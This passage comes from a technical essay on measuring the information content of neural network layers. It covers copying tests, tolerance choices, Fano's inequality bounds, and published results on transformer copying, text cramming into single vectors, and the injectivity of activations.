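3. Record the activation vector of every string about ten times, with different batch sizes or on different hardware, to find the size of the jitter.
4. Compute the measure.
5. Multiply the layer's activations by 1,024 and then by 1/1,024, compensating in the next layer each time, and compute the measure again. Powers of two avoid new rounding errors. In a ReLU network, also try a different factor for each neuron.
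6. Retrain with other layer widths, using several random starts for each.
7. Scan the tolerance and look for the first plateau above the jitter.
8. Repeat the measurement on a constant map, which returns the same string for every input and so needs zero bits.

Exact copying matters because it lets us know the layer's true size. If all 256 outputs are correct and all the information used to produce them passes through the layer, the layer has at least 256 states. If it is also deterministic, it has exactly 256. If the network gets only 99% of digits right, we no longer know the true size. With independent errors, such a network returns only 92% of the strings correctly.

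Layers narrower than n neurons need a decoder with hidden layers of its own, because one threshold per digit can't recover all the strings. Training may never produce some of the codes. In the encoder problem, for instance, networks often learned intermediate values instead of a strict binary code. The hand-built single-neuron and one-hot codes are therefore worth running alongside the trained networks.

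The whole procedure should also be repeated at two or three other values of n to expose coincidences such as the coding rate of 8.4 bits for the one-hot code.

### The constant map as a control

A network can learn the constant map by setting the hidden layer's outgoing weights to zero and storing the answer in the output biases. The hidden layer may still have a different activation vector for each string, as the untrained random neuron did. A measure of what the layer holds can therefore correctly give 8 bits, even though the output-based size is 0.

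Weight decay doesn't remove the difference. Suppose it shrinks every incoming weight by 0.01% per step once the outgoing weights have reached zero. After 100,000 steps, those weights are about 1/22,000 of their former size, and the 256 vectors are closer together but still distinct.

A stricter control is to set the layer's incoming weights to zero, so that every string gets the same vector, and then add jitter of the size recorded from the copying network. Every measure should give 0 bits. Measures that adapt to the layer's own spread fail badly. With eight neurons and independent jitter, the participation ratio is about 8, the same as for the one-neuron-per-bit code. Binning fitted to each neuron's range also counts the jitter as real activity.

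The common failures have recognisable symptoms:

| Result at n = 8 | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| More than 8 bits, and rising as more runs are added | The tolerance is smaller than the jitter |
| Fewer bits after the activations shrink | The tolerance is in fixed units |
| A size that grows with the number of hidden neurons | The measure adds up neurons or counts directions |
| 8 bits for some random starts and fewer for others | The tolerance exceeds the smallest distance in some networks |
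| 8 bits for the trained constant map, 0 for the stricter control | The measure counts information the network doesn't use |
| Well above 0 for the stricter control | The measure counts jitter |
| About 8 bits at n = 8, but not n bits at other lengths | Coincidence |

If a layer has fewer than 8 bits at every tolerance and the network still copies exactly, some of the string is probably bypassing the layer.

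### An experiment with 5-bit strings

A team at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, ran part of this procedure on different functions during a research sprint. They tried to determine when two networks do the same thing internally by comparing the information in the networks' layers.

Their networks read 5-bit strings and returned one bit. In the simple task, the correct answer was the first digit. In the complex task, it was a random bit chosen once for each string. They trained 20 networks on each task, although some of their graphs cover 200. They counted two activation vectors as the same if the average absolute difference per neuron was at most 10⁻⁵.

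The team then computed each layer's mutual information with the input and with layers of other networks. To compare two layers, they divided the mutual information by the joint entropy, which gives 1 if each layer determines the other. The lowest mutual information with the input was lower for the simple task, which suggested that networks trained on it could discard more of the string. The team found the graphs hard to interpret and counted the results as evidence against their theory, but even more against their choice of experiment.

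They also doubted their thresholds. One member called choices such as when to treat the loss as zero "pretty random" and thought they could greatly affect the information measurements. Another wrote that they hadn't understood the effect of the tolerance well enough to distinguish it from evidence about the theory.

Neither task could have settled that doubt, because we don't know how many bits the hidden layers hold in either one. There are 32 strings, so a layer can hold up to 5 bits. Both tasks need only 1 bit by the last hidden layer, so any figure between 1 and 5 is possible. The tasks differ in how much the weights must store, since the random answers amount to a table of 32 coin flips. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) used random binary inputs and labels to measure this storage, and divided the information a network had learned about the labels by its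 number of parameters.

The identity map over 5-bit strings would have been a useful check on the tolerance, because every layer must then give 5 bits. In a one-neuron-per-bit code with five neurons, two strings that differ in one digit have an average difference of s/5, so the team's tolerance separates them if s is above 0.00005. In a layer of 100 neurons where only one neuron differs, that neuron's gap must be above 0.001. The tolerance can also be too small. If every activation is between 128 and 256, single-precision rounding error alone can make two runs of the same string count as different.

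### How many samples are enough

Running all the strings through the network avoids a problem that affects most measurements on larger networks. If we estimate entropy by counting how often each activation vector occurs among m samples, the estimate can't exceed log₂ m, which it reaches when all m vectors are different. With 10,000 samples the limit is 13.3 bits, whether the strings have 20 digits or 2,000. The symptom is an estimate that rises by one bit each time the number of samples doubles.

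Random sampling causes errors even when the number of samples looks sufficient. If we draw 256 strings at random from the 256 possible ones, with repeats allowed, we get about 162 different strings on average. The entropy estimate for a perfect copying layer is then about 7.2 bits, while running each string once gives exactly 8 bits.

More sophisticated estimators have a limit too. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves one for any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information. If the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution, then with probability at least 96% the method returns no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 34 bits for 10,000 samples.

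A sample without repeats gives little information about how many items there are. If 10,000 draws are all different, the set could contain 2^100 items or only five billion, since 10,000 draws from five billion items have only about a 1% chance of containing a repeat. A lower bound that is valid in both cases can't be much above log₂ of five billion, which is about 32 bits.

McAllester and Stratos also examine MINE, an estimator that trains a neural network to maximise a lower bound on mutual information. They argue that a reliable estimate of that bound from N samples can't exceed ln N nats, or log₂ N bits, which is again 13.3 bits for 10,000 samples. They found an error in the MINE paper's proof that far fewer samples are enough.

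These limits apply to methods that must work for every distribution. In the identity test, we choose the distribution of the strings, so we know that H(X) = n without estimating it. We only need an upper bound on H(X|T), the uncertainty about the string that remains once the activation vector is known, and we can get one from the network's copying errors.

### Turning copying errors into bits

Fano's inequality gives this upper limit. Let p be the fraction of strings that the network gets wrong. Someone who sees the output and wants to know the input first has to learn whether the output is right. This takes at most h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. If it is wrong, they also have to learn which of the other 2^n − 1 strings is correct. Therefore

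H(X|T) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(2^n − 1),

and the layer holds at least n minus this amount.

For n = 8 and p = 0.1, the two terms are 0.47 and 0.80 bits, so the layer holds at least 6.7 bits. This lower bound is 7.8 bits if the network gets 1% of strings wrong and 3.0 bits if it gets half of them wrong. A network that guesses is wrong 255 times out of 256, which gives a bound of exactly 0.

The bound is exact for a noisy layer that passes on the string 90% of the time and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 255 at random. For a deterministic layer, the bound is lower than it could be, because a network that returns 230 of the 256 strings correctly must have at least 230 states, or 7.8 bits by the counting argument.

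Because Fano's inequality uses only the error rate, it also works for strings that are too long to enumerate. Suppose a network copies 10,000 random strings of 100 digits without a mistake. With 95% confidence, its error rate is below 0.03% and the layer holds more than 99.9 bits. This bound can be far above the limits of 13.3 and 34 bits because we know the distribution of the strings.

Applying the inequality to each digit works better for very long strings. If a network copies 1,000-digit strings with 1% of the digits wrong, almost every string contains an error, and the bound for whole strings is close to zero. But the uncertainty about each digit is at most h(0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits, so the layer holds at least 919 bits.

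Even when copying accuracy is low, the layer may contain the string in a form that this decoder can't read.

### Copying with a fixed-size memory

The largest experiments on copying test language models that read a text into a memory of fixed size. The bound of Jelassi and colleagues from the first section limits a model with b bits of memory to copying at most a fraction 2^(b−n) of all n-bit strings. A model whose memory is ten bits too small therefore fails on at least 99.9% of them.

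Jelassi and colleagues used strings of random letters to compare transformers with Mamba, a model with a fixed-size memory, at about 160 million parameters each. They also included an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, with about 40 million. When trained on strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM didn't learn the task. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

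A string of 300 letters contains 1,410 bits. Even the memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers from the first section can hold more than 20 times as much. The experiments therefore tested how easily these models learn to copy more than how much their memories can hold. Failure to copy doesn't set an upper limit on a model's size, although perfect copying does set a lower one.

The transformers also had a weakness that the identity map would expose. They find their place in the text by looking up the last few letters they wrote, so copying fails when the string contains a long repeated passage. In a random string of 300 letters, the chance that any five-letter sequence occurs twice is below 1%. For 300 random binary digits, the sequences must be about 24 digits long to keep the chance that low. The identity test also includes strings such as 00000000, where looking up earlier digits doesn't identify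 the position.

*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) lists later results of the same kind. For example, recurrent models can't reliably retrieve information from a text when their memory grows more slowly than the text, even if they write out intermediate steps.

*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) gives the most general version. The model reads a list of keys, each paired with a random value from a vocabulary of V tokens, then must return the value for one key. Storing n pairs takes at least n log₂ V bits. Zhou uses Fano's inequality to prove that no model can combine a fixed amount of computation per token, a fixed-size memory, and recall that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Zhou classifies 52 architectures and finds that each has at most two of the three properties. In tests on five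 of them, recall stayed below the theoretical limit.

For example, if a memory has 32,000 bits and each value is one of 50,000 tokens, each value needs 15.6 bits and the memory can hold at most 2,050 values without error. If a tenth of the answers may be wrong, the inequality reduces the requirement to 13.6 bits per value, which raises the limit to about 2,360.

Zhou also has to exclude real numbers of unlimited precision, because a single one could store unlimited information. Zhou's definition of a fixed-size memory excludes them by limiting the number of bits needed to describe the state. Zhou says that another assumption, which limits how much an update can magnify a difference between two states, also excludes them, but it isn't enough by itself. An update that adds the new digit to the state and halves the result shrinks every difference, yet the state still contains all the digits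 read so far as a binary fraction.

### Packing a text into one vector

*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) proposes that AI agents read the results of their tools as short lists of vectors instead of text. It defines the capacity of these vectors as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable codewords, which is a state count. By this definition, 17 two-valued coordinates hold as much as one token from a vocabulary of 128,256. But capacity is only an upper limit on what a network can use.

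Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a language model can recover from one vector. For each text, they placed a trainable vector in front of it and kept the model's weights fixed. They adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly.

Alongside the longest text that met this standard, they report the information gain. This is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's total prediction loss on the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model they tested, the results were:

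| Text | Longest text (tokens) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

With random words the text is only half as long, but the number of bits hardly changes. The model can predict much of an ordinary text by itself, so the vector has to supply only the rest. This is good evidence that bits are a better unit than tokens for measuring how much the vector stores. The vector consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it could store 65,536 bits, and the model used about 7% of that.

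The average information gain would be a lower limit on the vector's size if the model's predictions without the vector matched the true probabilities of the texts. They don't match exactly, and part of the gain may come from correcting this mismatch. For example, a vector that only shifted the model's predictions toward sequences of unrelated words would also reduce the loss on random text. This problem doesn't arise with uniformly random strings, because we know each string has n bits.

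Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a second problem. Kuratov and colleagues had measured accuracy with teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token after seeing the correct earlier ones, so part of the string bypasses the vector. When Tarasov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.96% of tokens right under teacher forcing, but average accuracy fell to 40% when the model had to continue from its own output. The errors were mostly in the first two tokens, after which the model continued from a wrong beginning.

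Their own method adds one token at a time and stops when it can no longer find a vector that reproduces the whole text. Under this stricter standard, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, with an information gain of 4,391 bits. The stricter standard therefore lowers the original large figure by only about a tenth.

These figures also depend on the decoder. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, briefly retrained them and repeated the test. Qwen3-8B could reproduce 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The vector has the same number of coordinates each time, so the change comes from the decoder. They describe the increase with depth as monotonic, but in their table SmolLM2-1.7B reproduces 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24.

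Part of the limit comes from the search for the vector. When Tarasov and colleagues wrote the vector as a learned combination of 256 directions, the full SmolLM2-1.7B went from 335 tokens to 957. The model and the vector's capacity were unchanged, but gradient descent found better solutions. All these results are therefore lower bounds on what one vector can hold for a given model.

The experiment also illustrates the weakness of measures based on spread. About 83 directions explained 99% of the variance among the successive vectors for Llama-3.1-8B as the text grew, but reproducing the text almost perfectly took substantially more directions. As in the unequal-scale code, directions with little variance carried information that the decoder needed.

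### Whether different prompts get different vectors

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, any two different prompts almost certainly have different activation vectors at the last token. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, random starting weights and a finite number of gradient descent steps.

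The proof resembles the argument about the untrained random neuron in the first section. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They then show that gradient descent has probability zero of moving the weights onto the set where the distance is zero.

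Since the theorem holds before any training, it doesn't show that the model has learned to preserve its input. It gives the size at a tolerance of zero, which is the logarithm of the number of possible prompts. Actual number formats can cap the size below this. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are more possible 3,863-token prompts than that, so some must share a vector.

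To look for collisions, Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through several language models and compared about 5 billion pairs of vectors. No two vectors were within 10⁻⁶ of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. But 100,000 different vectors amount to only 16.6 bits, so the experiment shows only that a layer's size is at least 16.6 bits. In a more targeted search, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. Gemma3-1B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so this gives a lower bound of 18 bits per prompt.

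They also recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm goes through the text from left to right, tries candidate tokens at each position and keeps the one whose activation vector matches. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the vectors at all positions, so each vector only has to identify one token given the ones before it. The experiment doesn't show that 20 tokens can be recovered from the last vector alone. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts a model as invertible only if the inverse can be found in practice.

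Nikolaou and colleagues also tested rounding, but on the weights. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose activations can still take many values, so it doesn't test the tolerance. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations in Llama and Qwen models, using one evenly spaced grid per layer. There were no collisions with 8 bits per neuron. With 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly in the deeper layers.

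Among 100,000 prompts, 1,713 separate colliding pairs would reduce the measured size only slightly, from 16.61 bits to 16.58. This test is a weak one for the layer, because 4,096 neurons with 4 bits each can still store up to 16,384 bits.

Von Strauss also counted the pairs within 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² of each other, a coarse scan of the tolerance. At full precision, noticeable numbers of pairs fell within these distances only in the early layers, and only at 10⁻². In the deeper layers, the count of different vectors therefore stayed nearly constant over at least four orders of magnitude, as it would on a plateau. But the number of prompts in the sample set the plateau's height. With the identity map, we can run every possible input, so the height of the plateau is the size of the layer.
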